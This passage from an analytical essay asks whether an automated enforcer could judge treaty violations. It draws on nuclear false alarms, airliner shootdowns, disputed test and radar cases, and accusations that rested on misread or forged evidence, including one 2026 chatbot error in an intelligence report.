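5. The enforcer would therefore have acted on a false alarm.

This holds for an enforcer connected directly to the 1983 computer. The obvious objection to the third step is that engineers could have written Petrov's reasons into the program. The program could start with a low base rate for surprise attacks, give less weight to data from new satellites, and treat a small number of detected missiles as evidence against an attack.

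Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and a top-rated alarm was 1,000 times as likely during an attack as without one. By Bayes' rule, the alarm would raise the odds of an attack to about 1 to 100. If a report of only five missiles was 20 times less likely in a real attack than in a false alarm, the odds would fall to about 1 to 2,000, and the program would hold back. But Soviet leaders in 1983 seriously feared an American first strike. If they had set the starting chance at 1 in 100, the program would have followed Petrov's reasoning and still put the chance of an attack at about one in three.

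Chatham House accepts that engineers could program in the number of missiles, but doubts that they could foresee every situation. The satellite false alarm supports this objection, because the designers had anticipated reflected sunlight and their precaution against it caused the alarm. But a cross-check does not require such foresight. A second satellite with a different view would have exposed the reflection even if nobody had thought of clouds, just as the direct sensor feeds exposed the false NORAD data before anyone knew the cause. The fourth step of the argument is therefore true of the 1983 system, but better design could change that.

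Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm, that an all-out nuclear attack needs many missiles, would be of little use in enforcing a treaty, because a state that secretly breaks a test ban may set off only one small explosion. If an enforcer dismissed small signals as implausible, a state could cheat by keeping its violations small. But a treaty enforcer would usually have more time. Waiting another 15 minutes in 1983 would have allowed radar operators to check whether the attack was real, but could have used up half of the Soviet Union's warning time. Waiting a week to freeze a state's reserves would usually do much less harm.

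### When people got it wrong

People have also fired because of false alarms. Less than four weeks before Petrov's decision, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Chatham House recounts that controllers had mistaken it for an American reconnaissance plane. The fighter pilot reported that the airliner's lights were flashing, but the controllers did not reconsider.

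The American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988 when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship. The US Navy's investigation attributed the misreading largely to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Software that checked the reported descent against the recorded altitude would have caught the error.

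On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. According to Iran's investigation, the crew had not realigned its radar after moving it, so the airliner appeared to be flying from a different direction. It said the operator could not reach his commanders and fired without the required permission. Canada and Ukraine rejected this account as incomplete. If it is right, an automated system using the same radar would have received the same wrong direction, but a lock that prevented firing without permission would have saved the aircraft.

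In all three cases, the people involved were expecting an enemy. Human review therefore gives the least protection in a crisis, when a false accusation would do the most damage.

Reviewers may also defer to the machine they are supposed to check. In a flight-simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants a computer aid that was usually but not always right. These participants missed events the aid didn't flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even when their training and reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested trust in AI advice on a security task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-trust it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the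 public, so trained officers might behave differently.

The officers of June 1980 showed some of the same deference. They could see that the sensors had detected nothing, but the blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces notes that they still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. The blog concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little, because operators follow checklists, and those checklists assumed an attack could come at any minute. It adds that a call to NORAD might not have settled the question if the screen had come from an AI that NORAD's own staff did not understand.

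### What the surviving cases can't show

These cases cannot show whether people or machines are better at recognising false alarms. If a false alarm had led to nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it, so every known nuclear false alarm is one that somebody caught. The record is also incomplete. The alarm of 28 May 1980 became public only in 2012, and Russian accounts mention other Soviet false alarms only briefly.

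The official American counts also set only a loose upper limit on the danger. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers considered 147 possible threats without a disaster. If each alarm carried the same independent risk of disaster, that record would rule out only risks above about 2% per alarm, at 95% confidence. At nearly 100 alarms a year, a 2% risk would mean about two disasters a year.

The public record on airliners is biased the other way. Mistaken shootdowns are hard to hide because they leave wreckage and grieving families, but a crew that correctly holds its fire may never appear in any public record. We therefore learn little about how often people get such decisions right by comparing Petrov with the crew of the Vincennes. Machines have no comparable record, because a person made the final decision in all these cases.

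## Ambiguous signals: four disputed cases from the Vela flash to Lop Nur

The early-warning alarms were resolved quickly because the missiles either arrived or did not. Accusations of treaty violations seldom have such a clear test. An ambiguous signal is a real reading that fits both a breach and an innocent explanation, so checking the sensor and its data link does not show which is correct. Its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, or the two sides cannot agree on its value.

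Governments can be unsure what happened or whether the treaty forbids it. More sensors may show what happened, but they do not help when both sides see the same building and disagree about whether the treaty allows it. *Technology and politics*, a chapter from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, argues that monitoring can at best identify suspicious activity, and that judging whether the activity is a violation is far more subjective and depends on the political mood of the time. An automated enforcer would have to make that judgement using rules that governments wrote before the dispute arose.

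### The Vela flash, 1979

Shortly before 1 a.m. universal time on 22 September 1979, two light sensors on the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash somewhere over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. The United States had launched the Vela satellites to detect nuclear explosions above ground, which a 1963 treaty prohibited. The main suspects, South Africa and Israel, both belonged to that treaty, so a nuclear test there by either would clearly have violated it, but whether a bomb had gone off was disputed.

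A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its own shock wave briefly hides it. According to Wright and De Geer's *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, the bomb heats the surrounding air into a fireball, which brightens as it grows and then dims as it cools. The shock front around the fireball is opaque at this stage and blocks the light of the hotter gas inside. As the front expands and cools further, it becomes transparent, and the brightness climbs to a second peak that lasts about 100 times as long as the first and contains 99% of the energy. Natural sources might match the brightness or the timing, but not both.

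Burr and Cohen (2016) report in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* that in October 1979 a CIA-sponsored panel of scientists found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. The White House then appointed eight outside scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineering professor, who concluded in May 1980 that the flash was probably not nuclear. Their main reason was a mismatch between the satellite's two sensors. One sensor was more sensitive, but any given reading on it should always have gone with the same lower reading on the other. This was true for the flash's first peak but not for its second. A distant explosion should look the same to two sensors about 30 cm apart, whereas an object close to the satellite might not. The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked loose debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. The Vela satellites had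 already recorded about a hundred other unexplained flashes, known as the "zoo".

Wright and De Geer reply that the sensors also diverged during a French test in 1974, though later in the flash. The panel had compared the 1979 signal with 12 earlier explosions, but its plots stopped at the point where such divergence normally began. A memory fault had also erased the second half of the signal from every explosion that Vela 6911 recorded between July 1972 and March 1978, so nobody knew what a complete nuclear signal from this ageing satellite should look like. Most debris from a meteoroid impact would have flown away from the sensors, and the panel never modelled the collision.

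They are less convincing when they estimate that only about one in 5,000 zoo events would be as faint and as long as the 1979 flash. Of the 83 zoo events they use, 39 were faint enough and 3 were long enough, which implies about one in 60 if the two properties are independent. Their stronger evidence is that no other zoo event had a first peak like that of a confirmed nuclear test.

The search for supporting evidence was also inconclusive. Air sampling by aircraft found no fallout, and a report of fallout in New Zealand rain proved to be a false alarm. However, the US Naval Research Laboratory traced underwater sounds to the area of South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. Citing this work, a senior defence intelligence official called the White House panel's report a "whitewash". A companion paper, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (De Geer and Wright, 2018), adds that Australian sheep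 had iodine-131, a product of nuclear fission, in their thyroid glands that October and November. The sheep could have grazed under the path of the fallout. The Naval Research Laboratory never released its sound study, so De Geer and Wright reconstructed its findings from letters and other reports.

A confirmed test could have forced President Carter to consider sanctions against Israel six months after he had brokered its peace treaty with Egypt. That gave his administration a reason to welcome the panel's doubts, but it does not show that the panel was wrong. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test. Burr and Cohen agree that it was a test, most likely an Israeli one, but describe the debate as open. The published evidence now favors their view but does not prove it.

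Press (1980), Carter's science adviser, wrote in *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion* that if the satellite had failed, it had "failed safe", because it had given a false alarm instead of missing a test. He wanted agencies to keep their detection thresholds low enough to produce occasional false alarms. Low thresholds, like NET-VISA's tolerance of false events, are safe only while people review the alarms.

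### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989

In 1983 American intelligence discovered a huge radar station under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only very limited missile defences, so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation. A large radar deep inside a country could help direct interceptors over a wide area. The treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to be located on the edge of national territory and face outward.

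The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 750 km from the nearest border and faced across some 3,600 km of Soviet territory, according to *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Dewey adds that American intelligence failed to detect the radar for about 18 months because it did not know to look there.

The dispute was about the radar's purpose, since nobody contested its location or orientation once the Americans had found it. The Soviet government said that it would track objects in space, and the treaty did not limit where such radars could stand. A Soviet position paper, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, objects in turn to a new American radar at Thule in Greenland, and Soviet officials complained about another planned for Fylingdales in England. The United States answered that it was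 modernising stations that predated the treaty.

Soviet officials privately knew that the American charge was correct. Katayev (1986), who worked on arms control for the Communist Party leadership, wrote in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. He added that Moscow had given the Americans "numerous explanations" about space tracking.

In 1987 the Soviet government let American visitors tour the unfinished station. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* described such access to a secret military site as almost unheard of, but the tour did not end the dispute. At a 1988 treaty review, the United States said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the Soviet Union demolished the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Soviet negotiators offered to turn it into a space research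 centre or run it jointly with the Americans, who refused.

In September 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze conceded to his American counterpart that the station was an early-warning radar and said its builders had chosen the site for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019), a specialist blog. He admitted the violation publicly that October, and workers began to dismantle the station in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). The Americans had been right about the breach for six years, but if Shevardnadze's account is true, those who thought the radar was meant to direct a missile battle were wrong about its purpose.

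### A private channel for complaints

The ABM Treaty had created the Standing Consultative Commission for disputes of this kind. American and Soviet officials met there in private to raise suspicions and ask for explanations. The commission had no judge and could not impose penalties, so it could settle a dispute only if both governments agreed.

Defenders of the commission point to the 1970s. American satellites had spotted new Soviet silos that looked as if they might hold missiles. Soviet officials explained at the commission that the silos were for launch control, and later observation supported this explanation. The Soviet side complained in turn that shelters the United States had put over its missile silos during construction work blocked the view of Soviet satellites, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller. Because the meetings were private, each government could explain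 itself or change what it was doing without publicly confessing to a violation.

Dewey, one of the critics, wrote that the United States had taken Soviet violations to the commission "with minimal results", and that its records remained closed even to Congress. He also thought that having a place to complain had encouraged American negotiators in the 1970s to accept weaker verification. The Krasnoyarsk case supports part of this criticism. American officials raised the radar at the commission, but the Soviet side kept claiming it was for space tracking, and foreign ministers finally settled the matter.

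Public pressure was slow too, and may have made it harder for Moscow to back down. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said that the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission and the Soviets determined not to give one. The commission worked for misunderstandings and for practices that a government was willing to change, but it could not resolve a dispute with a government that kept giving a false explanation. Designers of an automated enforcer could copy the useful part of the commission by sending the accused state a private query before any penalty, with a deadline so that the state could not stall for six years.

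### Novaya Zemlya, August 1997

On 16 August 1997, less than a year after Russia signed the test ban, seismic stations detected an event of about magnitude 3.6 near its Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. According to Pellegrino (2019), American officials had also observed activity at the site that resembled preparations for earlier nuclear tests. RFE/RL reported that CIA analysts initially told senior officials the event was a nuclear explosion. Russia denied this and demanded an apology.

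The location soon cast doubt on the accusation. The delay between the P-waves and the slower S-waves at each station shows how far away an event was. Ringdal (1997), of the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, reports that its scientists "very quickly" placed the event under the Kara Sea, at least 100 km from the test site. Their best estimate had an error of about 10 km, though they could not determine the depth. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* used two other stations and reached a similar location. It also found that the relative strength of the P-waves and S-waves matched earthquakes in the region and differed clearly from past nuclear explosions there. A small aftershock at the same place a few hours later was another sign of an earthquake.

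The American government took much longer to drop the charge. By mid-September, a classified Air Force study had judged the event most likely a small earthquake, according to Nilsen (1997). The CIA waited until 4 November, 80 days after the event, to announce that a panel of outside experts had found it was not nuclear. The panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* criticised this as an evasion that made the monitoring network look weaker than it was. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* reports that some officials and scientists attributed the delay partly to the fact that the CIA and senior policymakers were reluctant to admit a mistake.

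The activity at the test site was real, and the CIA's panel agreed that Russia had carried out experiments related to nuclear weapons there. Russia said these were subcritical tests, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The test ban permits them, and the United States was conducting similar ones in Nevada. The seismic reading and the activity at the site had separate causes, but they had seemed to confirm each other because any earthquake near a busy test site looks suspicious.

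### Lop Nur, June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the test ban, which both countries have signed but not ratified. DiNanno said that China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic waves. Another official later put the magnitude of the 2020 event at 2.75.

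The test-ban organisation in Vienna (CTBTO) initially said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Eleven days later, it reported two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 universal time (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that, so the CTBTO could not determine their cause from the data. The published coordinates are about 60 km apart. If accurate, they would be hard to reconcile with a single explosion, but locations for such weak events can be imprecise.

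Liang reports that NORSAR also found a small signal from the region at 9:18. Its P-waves were strong compared with its S-waves, as in an explosion, but an earthquake can look similar when the observations come mainly from one good station. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

Decoupling could explain why a test left so little trace. The largest recorded reduction in seismic signal, in a salt dome, was a factor of 70. In hard rock the factor would be about 20 to 40, which would make a 300-tonne explosion look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site well suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's known tests there took place in granite and other rock. Decoupling also makes the accusation harder to disprove, because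 it would account for missing evidence.

Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site or in the same tunnels without leaving anything visible from above.

In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched the test-ban network's data for events that its normal processing had missed. The method compares new signals with recordings of past events nearby and can detect much weaker signals than normal processing can. It found 30 events in the wider region over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. universal time, which suggested mining and other industrial work. Kitov did not identify any of them as a test, and analysts have not reviewed the automatic results.

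At that rate the method would find more than 3,600 events a year, whereas the Vienna centre's reviewed bulletin averaged about 220 a year for a larger surrounding area. An enforcer that used the more sensitive method to catch small tests would therefore have far more innocent events to rule out. Better monitoring can produce more ambiguous evidence, as the game theorist Barry O'Neill also concluded from a different argument.

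The law is less settled than it was for the Vela flash. Liang writes that all the countries that negotiated the test ban understood it to prohibit any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Rodgers and Bermudez reply that the treaty contains no agreed definition, and that the line between a permitted experiment and a forbidden one is technically hard to draw. They also raise the possibility that a safety experiment accidentally released nuclear energy, as happened in several American tests in the 1950s. An enforcer would need to know whether such an accident counts as a breach.

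China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others. The United States therefore had a possible motive to exaggerate, but its intelligence agencies may also have unpublished evidence.

By September 2026 the two governments were holding confidential talks about China's growing arsenal and American doubts about its compliance, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). The talks took place alongside meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca and covered new methods of verification, while China continued to deny the charge, according to Govorit Moskva's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of the same report. Reports followed in October that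 the two sides had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, an idea China had raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). According to *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, the United States was also open to visits to test sites, but China still refused any talks that might limit its arsenal. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) describes how American scientists have meanwhile set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled tests.

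### What a fixed rule would have done

An automated enforcer handling all four cases with the evidence available at the time could have followed a simple rule and acted whenever the main evidence pointed to a breach. A stricter rule would also have required supporting evidence of a different kind.

| Case | Act on the main evidence | Also require a different kind of evidence | What is known now |
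|---|---|---|---|
| Vela | Finds a breach but no culprit | Waits | Unproven, but leans towards a test |
| Krasnoyarsk | Acts, correctly | Waits, because satellite pictures are the only evidence | Breach, admitted in 1989 |
| Novaya Zemlya | Acts, wrongly | Acts, wrongly | Almost certainly an earthquake |
| Lop Nur | Waits | Waits | Unresolved |

The stricter rule would have delayed the one finding we know was correct without preventing the one we know was wrong, because the activity at the Novaya Zemlya test site would have counted as the second kind of evidence. A more useful rule there would have been to wait for a precise location and drop the case if the test site lay outside the margin of error. That rule would have required a search for evidence that could clear the accused as well as evidence that supports the charge. Four cases, all famous because people disagreed about them, are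 too few to show how often either rule would fail.

Neither rule would help identify the state responsible for a test. In the Vela case, even proof of a nuclear explosion would not have done so. South Africa was the most widely discussed suspect at first, because it was the only country in the region close to having a bomb. But American nuclear intelligence specialists thought it lacked the expertise for a test this small, according to Burr and Cohen. An enforcer that blamed the nearest capable state could have punished South Africa for an Israeli test.

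The Krasnoyarsk rule would also have depended on its drafters' choices. A rule based only on a radar's position and direction would have caught the Soviet Union in 1983, but it might also have penalised the United States for Thule and Fylingdales. If the rule exempted space-tracking radars, the enforcer would have had to judge the purpose of an unfinished building.

Waiting helps only if better evidence is likely to arrive. After the Vela flash, investigators had little time to find fresh fallout, because iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days and less than 1% remains after eight weeks. At Novaya Zemlya, a short delay would have given investigators a reliable location and avoided a false accusation. The Federation of American Scientists expected that accusation to play a key role in the coming American debate on whether the test ban was verifiable. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999,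 though for many other reasons as well.

At Krasnoyarsk, waiting did little military harm, because a 30-storey radar is hard to hide and this one never entered service. The political harm was greater. The dispute held up a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons and strengthened President Reagan's argument for his own missile-defence programme, as the Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted.

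The harm from leaving the Lop Nur dispute unresolved depends on whether China conducted a nuclear test there. Liang cites a 2012 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that secret tests below 100 tons could help a country check the safety of its weapons and develop simple low-yield bombs. Larger tests, up to 1,000 tons, could help it improve its designs. If China did test, it has had six years to use the results. If it did not, an accusation it cannot disprove may still give the United States a reason to resume testing. The test ban treaty provides for on-site inspections that could address such disputes, but only after it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications.

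## Accusations of weapons violations built on mistaken or forged evidence

It is still unclear whether China tested a bomb in 2020. In several older disputes, investigators eventually found that one government had accused another based on genuine evidence that analysts had misread, an informant's lies, or a forged document. A second laboratory or a site visit can correct a misreading. Investigators usually have to question an informant again to expose a lie, and they need authentic papers for comparison to expose a forgery.

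### Honest misreadings

*The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) describes how US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union in September 1981 of supplying its allies in Southeast Asia with mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill. Investigators collected leaves with yellow spots, and a university laboratory in Minnesota reported toxins in a few samples.

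American and British government laboratories tested many more samples and could not confirm the result. The spots turned out to be mostly pollen. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues noticed that the grains had lost their protein, as pollen does when a bee digests it. In Thailand in 1984, they stood under a shower of droppings from wild honeybees, which left the same kind of spots. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) point out in *Yellow Rain* that the US government nevertheless included the charge in its first report to Congress on Soviet arms control violations, in 1984, and was still repeating it in 1987.

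The bees explain the spots but not all the illnesses and deaths that refugees reported. The evidence better supports explanations involving no chemical or biological weapons other than riot-control agents, though some former officials still believe that toxin attacks took place.

Chemical evidence was also central to the American attack on the Al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan. Cruise missiles destroyed the factory in August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa. US officials said that soil from near the plant contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that they disclosed little else, except that the sample was collected two months before the attack and analysed by a laboratory a month later. Without the method or the raw results, other chemists could not check the finding. Some suggested that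 the laboratory had confused EMPTA with a farm insecticide of similar structure, as with the pesticide leak in the Norland example.

A chemist working for the factory owner's lawyers later tested soil from the site and found neither EMPTA nor the compound it breaks down into. The samples were taken after the attack, so they don't prove the first result was wrong. But the United States opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation, which might have settled the question, and nobody has produced evidence that the factory made nerve agent.

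A ship's cargo was easier to check. In July 1993 American intelligence concluded that the Chinese freighter Yinhe was carrying two ingredients for poison gas to Iran. According to ADST (2018), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, the diplomats first asked China's foreign ministry whether selling such a chemical abroad would be illegal, and mentioned the ship only after the ministry said it would be. China angrily denied the charge. American ships and planes followed the Yinhe around the Persian Gulf while diplomats looked for a port that would admit it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. Saudi officials finally led a search of its 600 containers, which found neither chemical.

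In spring 2026 the United States nearly boarded another Chinese ship. According to a CNN story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), the military planned to intercept the ship, then in the Middle East, after a military intelligence report stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) recounts that an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and that officials discovered the error shortly before the operation. Nobody appears to have intended to deceive. But once the chatbot's mistake was in an official report, it looked like any other intelligence, and an automated enforcer that accepted such reports could have acted on it.

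American analysts also suspected in 1998 that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. North Korea had promised in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme. It first demanded $300 million for access but later accepted food instead, according to NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit. A team of 14 American specialists visited in May 1999 and found that most of the tunnels were still bare rock. The State Department judged the site unsuitable for a plutonium reactor in a report reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). A second team found no changes a year later. Critics replied that North Korea could still convert the tunnels to nuclear use, which the inspections could not rule out.

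The last misreading concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to import. The CIA asserted that they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Centrifuge specialists at the US Energy Department disagreed, partly because the tubes had the same diameter as a rocket that Iraq already made. *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* (Warrick, 2003) reported that Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, rejected the claim in March 2003, after President George W. Bush had used it in two major speeches.

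### An informant who lied

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany. According to Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, German intelligence questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. He told them he had worked on vehicles for making germ weapons since 1995, and named six sites where Iraq might be hiding them. American agencies relied mainly on him when they stated in October 2002 that Iraq had mobile factories for such weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the factories to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

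German officials later told the reporters Drogin and Goetz that they had warned the Americans about Curveball. They said he had never claimed to have produced germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. A CIA officer also described warning the agency's director, George Tenet, by telephone. According to the officer, Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was "exhausted", the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported. Tenet did not recall any such warning.

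After the invasion, American forces found two trailers that seemed to match the story. British, American and UN weapons experts concluded in May 2003 that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons, but Leading to War recounts that the Bush administration kept calling them weapons laboratories for eight months. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in 2004, after its officers finally questioned him in person. The WMD Commission, which Bush appointed to investigate the failure, noted that postwar searches had found no mobile germ-weapon factories. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

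### Forged letters and a forged telephone call

In October 2002 the American embassy in Rome obtained letters describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. President Bush told Congress in January 2003 that, according to the British government, Saddam Hussein had sought uranium from Africa. Britain maintained that it had intelligence other than the letters to support this claim, and an official British review later agreed.

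The United States gave the letters to the IAEA in early February. Inspectors compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, as the American broadcaster VOA reported. CNN (2003) described some of the mistakes they contained:

- The signature of Niger's president looked "childlike" and was clearly not his.
- A letter dated October 2000 was on the letterhead of a military government from the 1980s.
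- The foreign minister who had supposedly signed that letter had left office 14 years earlier.

ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the letters were not authentic. Four days later a CIA memo, *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), accepted this and noted that the United States had expressed doubts about the letters when it handed them over. The invasion of Iraq began the following week.

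The IAEA exposed the forged papers in about a month. The American government had held them for four months without doing so, partly because CIA analysts first received the text as a translation, in February 2003. The translation left out the mistakes in grammar and format that gave the forgery away. An automated enforcer that reduced every document to plain text would lose the same clues.

A cruder forgery caused a diplomatic dispute in December 2026. An anonymous account posted what it called the transcript of a phone call in which President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Andy Burnham of Britain planned to blockade the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. The post was in Japanese, with an English translation. Both governments denied the call took place. Russian officials treated the text as genuine and summoned both ambassadors, and Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told journalists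 that Russia saw no point in talks with European countries on ending the war in Ukraine (Eyal, 2026, *A fake document alleging aggression against Russia is an ominous warning*).

The mistakes were again easy to find. An image supplied with the text dated the call to 2008, according to The News International's *Russia summons UK and French ambassadors over 'fake' Burnham-Macron Ukraine call transcript* (2026). The Japanese journalist Takashi Hirano noticed that the spelling of Burnham's first name made sense only if the writer had copied it from Cyrillic. Pointing this out did not sway the Kremlin, whose spokesman said it had "no doubt" that the transcript was real. Meduza's *France and Britain say Russia’s fake transcript of a call* (2026) cites sources close to the Kremlin who attributed the forgery to consultants working for the Russian presidency. If they are right, the accuser had made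 the evidence itself and already knew it was false.

Hirano thinks that a careless person translated the text, because a machine would have avoided some of its mistakes. Future forgers can use AI to avoid such mistakes. Software could have found the wrong foreign minister in the Niger letters within seconds, but a forger with the same software could have corrected the name before anyone saw it. Checking documents against records that the forger cannot see or alter, such as Niger's own register of outgoing letters, will remain useful for longer.

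An AI-generated picture has already been used to support a chemical weapons accusation. During a border conflict in July 2025, a spokesperson for Cambodia's defence ministry accused Thailand of using "toxic military smoke", according to AAP's *Airshow footage misrepresented to imply Thai chemical attack*. Thailand denied the accusation. A senior official in Cambodia's finance ministry then shared a picture that appeared to show a Thai jet releasing the smoke, and people reposted it more than 10,000 times. Thai PBS's *Cambodia accuses Thailand of using fighter jets to release toxic smoke* (2025) found that the picture was AI-generated.

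### How long the errors lasted

Exposure took between five weeks and two years, counting from the first public or formal accusation:

| Accusation | Time until strong contrary evidence | What the accused state received |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow rain, 1981 | About 2 years, to the bee explanation | No retraction |
| Yinhe, 1993 | 6 weeks | An expression of regret |
| Al-Shifa, 1998 | 6 months, to independent soil tests | No apology or payment |
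| Kumchang-ri, 1998 | 9 months | Food aid |
| Aluminium tubes, 2002 | 6 months | No apology or payment |
| Curveball's laboratories, 2003 | 3 months, to the finding on the trailers | No apology or payment |
| Niger letters, 2003 | 5 weeks | No apology or payment |

China asked for an apology and $13 million in damages over the Yinhe. The State Department called the incident "unfortunate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. The United States insisted that the food for North Korea was purely humanitarian, as the Arms Control Association reported. The food was not compensation for a false charge either, since the two governments agreed on access before anyone knew what was in the tunnels.

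### Why weak evidence looked strong

American officials often counted one source several times. Curveball's interviews produced about a hundred separate intelligence reports, so one man's story looked like a large body of evidence. US agencies had also received summaries of the Niger deal from a foreign intelligence service, and later concluded that these came from the same forged letters. An anonymous account with 16 followers posted the Macron transcript. Two war bloggers picked up the post within minutes of each other, and the state news agencies RIA Novosti and TASS then cited one of the bloggers, according to Meduza (2026).

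Repeated reports from one person add little evidence, as do readings from sensors that share a fault. Suppose a defector would describe secret laboratories 90% of the time if they existed and 10% of the time if they did not, a likelihood ratio of 9. If the chance that they existed was 5% beforehand, one report would raise it to about 32%. Software that counted three of the defector's reports as three independent witnesses would put the chance above 97%.

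Analysts also used their strong prior beliefs to explain away contrary evidence. Iraq had hidden a germ-weapons programme from UN inspectors until 1995. When satellite pictures showed a wall where Curveball had described trucks driving in and out of a building, analysts suspected that Iraq had built the wall to deceive them. The same reasoning could have dismissed almost any structure that contradicted his story.

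Doubts about informants also failed to reach the people who needed to know. In May 2002 the Pentagon's intelligence agency labelled another informant on the mobile laboratories a fabricator, but the warning was not kept with his earlier reports, and Powell's speech relied on him too. An agency may also publish only the results that support its case. If a laboratory wrongly reports EMPTA in 1 clean sample in 100, an agency that tests soil from 100 innocent factories should expect about one positive result. Outsiders who hear only about that result cannot tell how weak the evidence is.

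How quickly the truth came out depended on whether neutral investigators had access. Inspectors could open the Yinhe's containers and walk through the North Korean tunnels, and both suspicions were dispelled within days of a visit. UN experts could not enter Laos or Cambodia to investigate yellow rain, and no neutral laboratory ever received part of the original Al-Shifa sample. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban on chemical weapons, now splits its samples between at least two laboratories and includes decoys with known contents to expose laboratories that report false positives.

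### When the accusation was right

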